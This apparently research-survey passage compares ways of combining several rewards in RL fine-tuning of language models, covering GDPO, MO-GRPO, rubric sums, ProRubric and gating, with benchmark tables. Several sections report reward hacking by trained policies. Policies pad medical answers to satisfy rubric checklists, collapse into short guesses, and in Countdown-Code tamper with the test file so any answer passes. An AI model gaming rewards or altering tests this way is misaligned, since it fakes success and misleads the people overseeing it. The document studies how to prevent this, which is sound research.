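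In training, GDPO did better than GRPO on most measures. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Liu and colleagues also trained three models on mathematics, with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks.

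| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both accuracy and length for every model, but all three models were less accurate than before training. On the easier benchmarks, the gap was usually smaller and GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate. With the 1.5B model, both methods reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO then recovered more of that loss, while GRPO's correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps.

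GDPO applies weights after standardising, so they still have an effect when every answer is wrong. In the earlier group of six long wrong answers and two guesses, a brevity weight of 0.1 would give the guesses an advantage of 0.17 instead of 1.73, before the batch rescaling. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, however, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points under GDPO and 0.4 under GRPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit.

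A later method, *CorrGRPO* (2026), adjusts the final rescaling for correlations between the rewards. When combined with GDPO, it multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor, so it changes the size of the update but not the balance between goals.

Not dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, would also preserve the size of a reward gap. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the tool-calling task, accuracy was about the same as with GRPO, but the model never produced the correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so format probably had too little influence without the division to magnify it. Li and colleagues trained Dr. GRPO on the equally weighted sum, and training collapsed in all four mathematics runs on the smaller Qwen models. Dr. GRPO should help most when the auxiliary reward has a small weight, but none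 of these experiments tested that.

### Where separate normalisation fails

MO-GRPO did no better than a plain sum in most of Li and colleagues' experiments. On the two smaller Qwen models, its pass@4 was within about 0.05 of the sum's for all four auxiliary rewards. With the brevity reward, both models again gave nine-token answers. With the reward for negative answers, accuracy was 0.024 and 0.020 on the Qwen models, and below 0.08 on both Llama models. Li and colleagues didn't test GDPO, but its extra rescaling doesn't alter the balance between rewards, so it would probably have failed similarly.

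The preference for scarce successes helps to explain this. Suppose a policy reasons well, and a group of eight responses contains six long right answers, one long wrong answer and one short wrong guess. The guess is the only short response, so its standardised brevity score is +2.65, which outweighs its −1.73 for correctness. Its advantage is +0.91, while each right answer gets +0.20. GRPO on the summed rewards would have given the guess and the six right answers the same advantage, +0.38. Separate normalisation therefore reinforces a shortcut most strongly when the policy has learned to do without it and so rarely uses it.

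In the two-action model, this can make guessing take over faster. With a success rate of 90% and a joint-success rate of 10%, the probability of guessing reached 99% after 7,186 updates under MO-GRPO and 10,235 under GRPO. If reasoning also earns the brevity reward fairly often, short responses are no longer rare and a guess gains less. A policy that mostly reasons keeps reasoning under MO-GRPO when the joint-success rate is above 18%, although one that starts out guessing more often can still collapse into guessing. This threshold rises to 49% when the success rate is 80%.

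This may be why Liu and colleagues had better results. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B already solved 84% of MATH benchmark problems and stayed within their 4,000-token limit 65% of the time, so many responses must have earned both rewards. In Li and colleagues' brevity experiments, fewer than 1% of responses earned both at the start.

Verma reports another failure, with the search agent that had five rewards. The method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, was also called GDPO. Verma distinguishes it from Liu and colleagues' algorithm, but both standardise each reward separately before combining them. None of the four versions beat an earlier agent trained on a single combined reward. The first failed, the second was unstable, the third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250.

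Verma blames correlations between the rewards, which made their contributions partly cancel. This would happen with rewards that conflict, such as those for basing answers on more evidence and for making fewer searches, but rewards that rise together would reinforce each other. Verma also notes in the log that the signal for correct answers became diluted, as Ichihara and colleagues' formula predicts. With five uncorrelated rewards of equal weight, each has a correlation of 0.45 with the advantage, so the four auxiliary rewards together can easily outweigh correctness. The evidence is limited because two of the four runs had technical failures, and the successful agent used a gated reward and a different method of stabilising training.

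### Combine first, then normalise

Standardising each reward and then taking a harmonic mean doesn't give the benefits of both methods, because standardised scores average zero, so some are always negative unless the whole group ties. In the remainder example, the long wrong answer fails on both counts but ranks highest, with a harmonic mean of −0.73, compared with −2.73 for the guesses and −4.73 for the long right answer.

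The geometric mean of two scores is not a real number when one is negative and the other positive. When both are negative, the minus signs cancel, so (−1, −1) scores the same as (1, 1).

Min works with negative numbers, and so does the smooth min that Gao and colleagues applied to separately standardised scores in their work on molecules. But standardising changes what the lowest score means. In the remainder example, min gives the guesses their correctness score, which is −0.58 because most of the group was wrong too. It gives the long right answer its brevity score of −1. On the original 0/1 rewards, min would have given all of them 0.

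The developer therefore has to take the harmonic or geometric mean of positive rewards first, and GRPO can then standardise the result. Because this order loses the automatic rescaling of each reward, the developer has to put the rewards on comparable scales beforehand, for example by converting each one to a score between 0 and 1 using a range measured before training. Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment, which used fixed scales, suggests that they needn't work much worse than automatic rescaling, at least while the measured ranges still fit the responses the policy produces.

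## What happens when a long checklist is added up into one reward?

Checklists avoid the problem of mismatched scales, because a grader scores every item 0 or 1. Developers use them to train models on tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a checklist, or rubric, of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. Another language model, the judge, then decides which criteria a response meets. The reward is

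R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They also tried having the judge read the whole checklist and give a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall.

### Easy and hard criteria earn the same

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a checklist for a user who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. It has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, and stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user has just said, has a weight of 8.

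If a policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, its average reward is Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Raising any pᵢ by 0.1 adds 0.1wᵢ / Σ wᵢ, however hard the criterion is and whatever else the response gets wrong. For example, correct triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) and a reminder to drink water might have equal weights. If the same amount of training can raise either triage from 50% to 55% or the reminder from 10% to 90%, improving the reminder adds 16 times as much reward. It is also easier to make up for a failure than with two rewards, because a policy that gets triage wrong can still earn reward on dozens of other criteria.

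Equal weights make every criterion worth the same reward only when the judge's verdicts are 0 or 1. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the judge returns a graded confidence score instead, the criteria it judges most decisively change the total most. Evening out these differences made one judge's rankings worse, partly because it magnified the noise on criteria that the judge could barely assess. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two responses worked better.

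### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts, using each prompt's summed checklist as the reward. It then tested the model on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and measured rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each conversation, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician criteria that training never used, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

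Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. On Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early. In repeat runs of the smaller model, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

The smaller model's average response grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case. One criterion is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. In another emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

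The size of the fall depends on which judge grades the answers. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with physicians nearly as well as physicians agree with one another. The loss was 8 points instead of 28 when the judge was related to the one used in training. But two judges that saw no checklist also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the comparisons with a clear winner.

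### Testing a reward before training

A developer can detect this incentive without training anything. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to medical prompts and recorded how the summed reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct material that nobody requested | +22.7 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
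| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Mention only the topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

The paraphrase shows that changes of about one point are probably noise. Deleting the most important advice therefore barely lowers the score, and an answer that also names one extra medical term should score about six points higher. Adding a needless test doesn't lower the score because the checklist has no criterion against it.

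### Criteria that count only together

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort the criteria into two to five groups, called dimensions, before training. A response earns a dimension's full weight if it meets every criterion in it, and nothing otherwise. The car-accident checklist becomes four dimensions: recognising the emergency (weight 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the tests to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20). ProRubric thus extends the AND rule for two 0/1 rewards to larger groups, then adds up the groups' scores.

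Let Wₖ be the weight of dimension k and W the total weight. If the criteria hold independently, the chance of meeting a whole dimension is the product of their probabilities, so the average reward is

E[R] = Σₖ (Wₖ / W) · ∏ᵢ pᵢ,

where each product covers the criteria in one dimension. Only one of these products contains a given pᵢ. Differentiating with respect to it removes pᵢ and leaves the others:

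∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / W) · ∏ⱼ pⱼ, over the other criteria j in dimension k.

The product is the probability that all the other criteria in the dimension hold. Under the plain sum, the same derivative is always wᵢ / W.

Suppose a dimension has four criteria of equal weight. If each of the other three holds 90% of the time, a small gain in the fourth earns 4 × 0.9³, or about 2.9 times what it would under the sum. If the others each hold half the time, the gain earns half what it would under the sum, and if they each hold 10% of the time, it earns 0.4%. A reminder to drink water is therefore worth little in a dimension where the triage is usually wrong. Real criteria aren't independent, since a response that gets the diagnosis right is more likely to recommend the right tests, but a gain in one criterion still earns more when the others hold more often.

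ProRubric also gives each dimension a failure clause. For the car accident, a response fails the emergency dimension if it presents the situation as non-urgent. The generating model writes the criteria and the failure clause into one paragraph, which the judge uses to give a single verdict. How strictly the clause is applied therefore depends on how the judge reads the paragraph, since no program multiplies separate verdicts together.

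In the editing test, naming an item raised the score by 2.2 points under ProRubric instead of 7.3, and the needless test lowered it by 5.8. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 2.2. This may be because the untrained model's answers already failed many dimensions, so the deletion couldn't lower their scores on those.

### Which changes helped

The researchers then varied one thing at a time. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on medical questions, averaged over three runs for each trained policy.

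| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Groups with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
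| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with one dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost under the sum. This is the clearest evidence that adding up the scores is itself harmful. The three runs with grouped criteria scored between 31.9 and 38.8, and even the lowest beat the best run with the sum, which scored 28.4. Scoring the whole checklist at once recovered slightly more, but that comparison is less clear because a judge giving one overall score can also consider faults that the checklist doesn't mention.

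Making responses 42% shorter hardly helped, so the policy's long answers were not the main cause. Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless tests. But only 13.5% of the criteria were critical, so if all the weights had started equal, the critical ones would have made up less than 40% of the total even after tripling.

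A penalty for drifting from the starting model worked much better with ProRubric than with the sum. With a coefficient of 0.01, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. With a coefficient of 0.04, both policies stayed close to the untrained model.

Reinforcement learning may not have been the best choice for this task. Fine-tuning the model to imitate a published set of good responses gave an appropriateness of 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Each response in that set had the highest rubric score of six candidates, so mild selection on a rubric score seems much safer than hundreds of steps of training on one. But imitation lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 41.1% to 36.0%, while ProRubric raised it to 43.9%.

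### What grouping leaves unsolved

ProRubric's appropriateness score of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. One reason could be that ProRubric still adds the dimensions together. In the car-accident example, a response that fails to recognise the emergency but passes the other three dimensions earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%.

Putting every criterion into one dimension removes this compensation, but it also removes much of the learning signal. Suppose a checklist has 30 independent criteria and a policy meets each one 90% of the time. It meets all 30 only 4% of the time, so about 29% of groups of eight responses contain a success. If a dimension had eight such criteria, the policy would meet all of them 43% of the time, and nearly every group would contain both successes and failures. In the actual runs with one dimension, 63–66% of groups had identical rewards, which provide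 no learning signal for GRPO.

Even so, the policy trained on one dimension scored the same for appropriateness as the one trained on several, 36.9, and lost only 1.5 points of coverage. If adding dimensions together explained most of the remaining gap, training on just one should have helped more, so something else must also be making the answers worse.

Partial credit, with the judge scoring each dimension from 0 to 3, did about as well as all-or-nothing credit. Requiring every criterion to be met therefore doesn't seem essential, as long as no single criterion earns a fixed amount by itself.

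An all-or-nothing reward can also work well on a whole checklist. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trained models to follow detailed instructions, rewarding only responses that met every criterion gave a score of 58.1. Rewarding the fraction of criteria met gave 53.6, and an equal mixture of the two gave 55.7. It probably helped that the strict reward matched how such benchmarks score responses. Missing an instruction also makes a response wrong, while leaving a reminder out of a medical answer may not.

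Whether summing the criteria does harm depends on the task. On a general measure of appropriateness, training on the sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered only about 3 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Science criteria often require a derivation, so a policy can't meet them just by naming a concept, and the wording of the dimensions seems to matter more.

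### Failures that no criterion mentions

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that adding a checklist up into one reward could make answers worse, but they explained it differently. They argue that a checklist can name the facts an answer should include but can't list every way an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

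They first separated this problem from mistakes by the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical checklists with either a weak or a strong judge, and used three stronger models to check the verdicts. With the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. When the three models compared responses using the checklist, the policy trained with the strong judge won on 85.8% of prompts, but without the checklist, the untrained model won on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

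Criteria that reward the presence of something made up 90.2% of the checklists' weight. The policy's success on these rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on criteria about correctness or things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they trained only one policy for each setting.

The ProRubric experiments support both explanations. Grouping identical criteria helped, so missing criteria can't be the whole cause. Another experiment added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. This raised the sum's appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did, and ProRubric's from 36.8 to 43.1. The gain isn't surprising, because the new criterion closely resembled the physician criteria used in the test, but it shows that a sum can improve when the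 checklist covers a fault it had left out.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add a more general measure of faults missing from the checklist. They treat checklist coverage as recall, the share of required content that the response includes. They split the response into sentence-sized units and measure precision, the share of units that are necessary and factually correct. Their reward, FORK, is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, so broad coverage can't make up for very low precision.

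With coverage as the only reward, the trained policy beat the untrained model in 10.6% of comparisons on medical test prompts. With FORK it won 68.0%, and on HealthBench its win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. Coverage stayed about the same and responses were 2.6 times shorter. These gains come from both measuring precision and using the harmonic mean, so they don't show how much the choice of mean contributed.

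### Prerequisites and random omissions

Some criteria matter only if others hold. For example, a response shouldn't get full credit for using evidence well if its facts are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent these relations as a graph that links each criterion to its prerequisites. If p is the judge's score for a criterion and q is the adjusted score of its only prerequisite, the criterion's adjusted score is

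p · (q + (1 − q)λ),

where λ is the fraction of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. They set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for criteria that apply only in certain situations. If a response scores 0.9 for using evidence but only 0.1 for getting the facts right, a strong link reduces the 0.9 to about 0.25. The adjusted scores are then added as usual.

This method, called GEAR, raised the average score on three benchmarks from 66.4 to 72.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.6 to 73.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. A strict version, which gave no credit when a prerequisite failed, did worse than the plain sum on both models, at 64.0 and 64.1. Under such a strict rule, one mistaken verdict can remove several rewards. In human-labelled cases, the strict version kept only 23% of the credit that responses deserved, while GEAR kept 65%.

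Randomly rearranging the links removed GEAR's advantage, so the particular prerequisites matter. But the three benchmarks also score responses with checklists, and such scores can hide the kind of damage seen in medicine. Lv and colleagues note that a graph can't supply a criterion that the checklist omits.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the criteria and their weights unchanged but ignore a random selection of the criteria at each training step. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science checklists and regularly graded the results with a stronger judge.

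On science questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8B policy peaked at 67.5 without dropout and averaged 50.4 late in training. With about half the criteria dropped, the score peaked at 69.8 and later averaged 57.4. On medical questions, the late average rose from 28.2 to 30.1. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Dropout slowed the decline in quality but didn't stop it, and most comparisons used only one run per setting.

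Dropout keeps the criteria's relative weights the same. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both triage and the reminder to drink water earn half as much on average. Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout helps by making shortcuts less reliable, since a response that stands out on only one criterion gains nothing when that criterion is missing. Near-duplicate criteria weaken this effect. If three criteria reward the same shortcut and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, all three are missing only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the stronger judge's scores on both subjects at every model size.

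## When is it better to give one goal priority?

Lv and colleagues added prerequisites to checklists, so that some criteria count only when others are met. The gated reward in the brevity experiments applied the same idea to two rewards, counting brevity only in correct answers.

### A gate on the primary reward

Li and colleagues call this gated reward Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). For a primary reward P and an auxiliary reward A, it is

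reward = P(1 + λA) / (1 + λ),

where λ is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. The table compares λ = 1 with the half-sum and min.

| Response | Half-sum | Min | TAG, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, long | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, short | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TAG scores only short wrong answers differently from the half-sum, and only long correct answers differently from min. A policy can therefore learn to solve problems with long answers first and shorten them later. With λ = 0 the formula reduces to correctness alone, and as λ grows it approaches the AND rule.

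In the two-action model with ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, guessing now earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 on average, and reasoning earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. The half-sum also gave reasoning 0.505, but it gave guessing 0.55.

In Theorem 2, Li and colleagues state that under TAG the probability of reasoning approaches 1 from any starting point if λ > 0, ρ > 0 and η < 1. Like their theorem on symmetric aggregates, this one assumes groups of at least two responses and average updates. The coin flips from the earlier explanation apply here too. If the first coin lands heads, both actions earn both rewards. If it lands tails, guessing gets 0 and reasoning gets 1/(1 + λ) with probability ρ, so on the same flips reasoning never scores lower than guessing and sometimes scores higher.

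The claim that any positive λ works rests on the unrealistic assumption that both actions are equally likely to satisfy both rewards. In practice, a bare guess is always short, so every correct guess earns the full reward. Suppose short answers are right with probability q, and long answers with probability p. Their average rewards are q and p/(1 + λ), so short answers score higher whenever q/p exceeds 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, a policy raises its average reward by switching from long answers that are always right to short ones that are right 60% of the time. At λ = 0.25, the short answers would have to be right more than 80% of the time.

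On Qwen3-1.7B, guessing without reasoning was right about 12% of the time. The policy trained on correctness alone was right 31% of the time, but only 4.3% of its responses were both right and short. Under TAG with λ = 1, this policy would score 0.18 and guessing would score 0.12. With λ = 4, the policy's score would fall to 0.10, below that of guessing. The run that used λ = 4 still kept its accuracy at 25% or higher, presumably because the policy learned to reason briefly before it learned to guess. With a large λ, a policy that learned to guess first could keep guessing.

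### How TAG performed

In the brevity runs, Qwen3-4B trained with TAG had a pass@4 of 0.581, close to the 0.634 from correctness-only training, and its responses were 44% shorter. The smaller model's responses were 33% shorter.

Li and colleagues also report that TAG matched correctness-only training when the auxiliary reward was for negative answers or for programs that finish within 3 milliseconds. The two methods had to match, because their rewards are equivalent under GRPO in those settings. All the right answers to a given problem have the same sign, so either all of them earn the bonus or none does. No correct program finishes in 3 milliseconds, so none earns that bonus. Each group therefore contains only two reward levels, one for right and one for wrong, and standardisation removes the size of the gap between them. The pass@4 differences of 0.002 to 0.013 between the paired runs are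 noise.

The 60-millisecond reward is a more informative test because correct programs can earn it. The last column of the table is the share of programs that were both correct and faster than the reference solution.

| Model | Trained on | pass@4 | Mean running time | Correct and faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correctness only | 0.325 | 359 ms | 0.103 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Sum | 0.096 | 12 ms | 0.043 |
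| Qwen3-1.7B | TAG | 0.355 | 307 ms | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-4B | Correctness only | 0.593 | 486 ms | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sum | 0.350 | 63 ms | 0.201 |
| Qwen3-4B | TAG | 0.595 | 434 ms | 0.215 |

TAG kept the programs correct, but they became only 11–14% faster on average and still took far longer than the 60-millisecond limit. On the larger model, the sum produced almost as many fast, correct programs as TAG, but also many more wrong ones. A developer who can test the programs and discard the failures might be less concerned about the sum's poor pass@4.

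With three rewards (correctness, brevity and negative answers), TAG kept the policy from drifting into negative answers while still shortening its responses. Summing the three rewards severely damaged correctness, as did randomly dropping rewards during training.

### Finding the primary reward by its drift

A gate requires someone to choose the primary reward, which Li and colleagues call the anchor. To choose it, they train a separate copy of the original model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far each copy has moved. The anchor is the reward whose copy moved least. Joint training then starts from the original model.

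They measure the movement as

drift = E[log(π_T(y) / π₀(y))] / E[length of y],

where π₀ is the starting model, π_T is the trained copy, and both averages are over responses y from the trained copy. The numerator is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is large when the copy often produces text that the starting model would almost never write.

If training replaces half of a model's responses with one stock answer that the starting model gave once in a million times, the reverse divergence is about 6.2. It rises to about 13.1 if the starting model gave that answer only once in a trillion times. The forward divergence is about 0.7 in both cases, because it averages over the starting model's responses, which almost never include the stock answer. In the experiments, using the forward divergence would have led to choosing brevity over correctness on Qwen3-4B.

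The reverse version chose correctness every time. On the two smaller Qwen models, the copies trained on auxiliary rewards drifted 2.8 to 23 times as far per token as the correctness copy in mathematics, and 12 to 21 times as far in programming. If the brevity copy writes 9 tokens and the correctness copy about 300, the brevity copy must drift more than 30 times as far per token to drift further per response. None of the mathematics ratios was that high, so the reverse version would probably have chosen brevity there if it had measured drift over whole responses.

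Low drift can also have causes unrelated to a reward's quality. If the model always passes a format check, every advantage is zero and training on that check doesn't change the model, so the method would select the check as the anchor. TAG would then be useless, because P would always equal 1 and the formula would become a plain sum of the remaining rewards. A reward that no response earns would also cause no drift, but as the anchor it would set every combined reward to zero. On a task where the model has a lot to learn, the method might choose either of these rewards over correctness.

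Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward. Their tests compared correctness only with artificial auxiliary rewards, so the right choice was already clear. The method would be more valuable for choosing between two plausible graders, but that remains untested.

### Gating a graded score

The gate that Verma built for the search agent works with graded scores. F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The four other terms form a bonus B, which consists of the reward for using the retrieved passages minus the three penalties. The total is

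reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · B,

where σ is the sigmoid. The bonus is multiplied by 0 when F1 is 0, by 0.17 when F1 is 0.3, by 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and by 0.73 when F1 is 1.

Verma's reason for preferring a smooth gate is weak because GRPO never differentiates the reward. Verma argues that with an abrupt gate, training would have to differentiate a jagged reward. In practice, a smooth gate helps by giving partial credit, but most of that credit comes from F1, because the sigmoid only varies between 0.5 and 0.73 over this range.

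Partial credit also lets a bonus partly make up for a low F1. An answer with an F1 of 0.3 and a bonus of 1 scores 0.47, slightly more than an answer with an F1 of 0.45 and no bonus. A plain sum would have given them 1.3 and 0.45, so the gate greatly reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Gating the penalties means that a completely wrong answer loses no points for wasteful searches, while a right one loses nearly the full penalty. If the penalties push B below about −1.37, a perfect answer scores lower than a completely wrong one, which gets 0. A developer who gates penalties should therefore cap the total penalty or shift the bonus so that it can't go negative.

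The gate improved the result but wasn't needed to prevent collapse, since the agent that Verma trained on a plain sum got worse without collapsing completely. A gate with a fixed weight, which didn't open as answers improved, did worst among the changes to the reward's structure. The agent trained on F1 alone did collapse, which is a reason to keep the auxiliary rewards in some form.

Verma warns that a gate can't help when success is close to zero, because it blocks the auxiliary rewards on almost every response, and suggests fine-tuning on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or beginning with easier problems. TAG has the same limitation, though with 0/1 rewards it is never worse off than correctness alone, because any group with both right and wrong answers still provides a training signal. A gate prevents the auxiliary reward from helping the policy learn intermediate skills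 before it can succeed at the task. For example, an agent that can't yet answer any question might benefit from first learning to write valid search commands, but a gate would not reward it for doing so. Gating brevity in mathematics loses little, because brevity isn't a step towards solving the problems.

### Multiplying when the checker can be fooled

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiply two rewards to make a model's correct answers resemble human ones. The first reward comes from a verifier, which checks whether a response is correct. The second comes from a discriminator, which learns during training to tell human demonstrations from the model's responses. This reward is D, the discriminator's estimate of how likely a response is to be human. The combined reward is D if the verifier passes the response and 0 otherwise.

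Using the estimate D itself, which lies between 0 and 1, avoids the problem of negative bonuses. The average reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average of D over passing responses. If that average were negative, passing the verifier more often would lower the reward.

In bug fixing, the combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human ones. A policy trained on the verifier alone was about as accurate, but it rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to. Damani and colleagues found that adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them made little difference. Small edits look more human than rewrites, so the discriminator consistently rewarded smaller edits, and this didn't interfere with fixing the bug.

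Giving one goal priority made a large difference on Countdown-Code, where the policy must combine a few numbers to reach a target and return its solution with a test file. The policy can cheat by changing the test file so that any solution passes. For example, the discriminator might give honest attempts 0.5 and tampered ones 0.02.

| Response | Verifier | Discriminator | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
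| Honest, solved | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest, unsolved | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tampered test file | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

Under the sum, a policy that solves 20% of the puzzles honestly averages a reward of 0.7, less than it would get by tampering every time. It would have to solve more than 52% honestly to get a higher reward than by tampering. Under the product, it averages 0.1 by being honest and 0.02 by tampering.

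With the product, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and the policy cheated about 1% of the time. Cheating appeared around step 30 but soon faded, probably because the discriminator learned to recognise it. The product worked even though 10% of the demonstrations, which came from an OpenAI model, were cheating. Training on the verifier alone led to cheating on more than 96% of problems, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent this.

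The product is symmetric, so the discriminator and the verifier limit each other equally here, although Damani and colleagues describe it as giving correctness priority. TAG with the verifier as its anchor and λ = 1 would have done worse than the product. A tampered file would earn 0.51 and an honest solution 0.75, so a policy with a 20% success rate would average 0.15 by being honest, less than by tampering. Giving credit for the primary reward on its own is safe only if the policy can't fake that reward.

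### A floor instead of a gate

A developer may not need every answer to be short, as long as enough of them are. Constrained training expresses this directly: maximise the average of P subject to the average of A being at least some floor θ. The usual method, Lagrangian relaxation, gives the policy the objective

E[P] + μ(E[A] − θ),

where μ is a multiplier that can't go below zero. While A is under its floor, training raises μ by a small step proportional to the shortfall, and once A is above the floor it lowers μ again. If the floor is 0.6, the current average is 0.2 and the step size is 0.5, then μ rises by 0.2. The developer chooses a level for the auxiliary reward, and training searches for the weight that produces it.

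The floor can also go on the primary reward. A developer might ask for the shortest answers that keep accuracy above 50%. Training can then trade any accuracy beyond 50% for brevity. If the policy can't reach 50%, the failure is fairly safe, because μ keeps growing and brevity gradually stops mattering.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to language models with several reward models, but their aim was to stop each reward from rising too far. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for word overlap with the original reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question or giving information. When they trained on either reward alone, an average of other text-quality measures rose at first and then fell. They called the reward's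 value at that peak a proxy point and used it as the target for that reward.

Some of the versions Moskovitz and colleagues tested required each reward to reach its target exactly. A reward's multiplier can then become negative, which penalizes the policy for going past the target. Other versions stopped rewarding a score once it had reached its target. They report that constraints improved the evaluation score, but someone has to find the targets first. The best pair of targets also differed from the two found separately, because the rewards were correlated. Finding the pair took several training runs, or one run that repeatedly checked the evaluation score and adjusted the targets.

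The Lagrangian method that Li and colleagues adapted for their experiments collapsed in all four mathematics runs on the smaller Qwen models. With the brevity reward, both models ended with nine-token answers, and with the reward for negative answers, pass@4 fell to 0.035 and 0.040. The collapse may have happened because a Lagrangian method trains on a weighted sum at any given moment, and the size of a weight has no effect under GRPO in groups that contain no right answer. A floor on average brevity also doesn't require the short answers to be right, so a policy can meet it by guessing.

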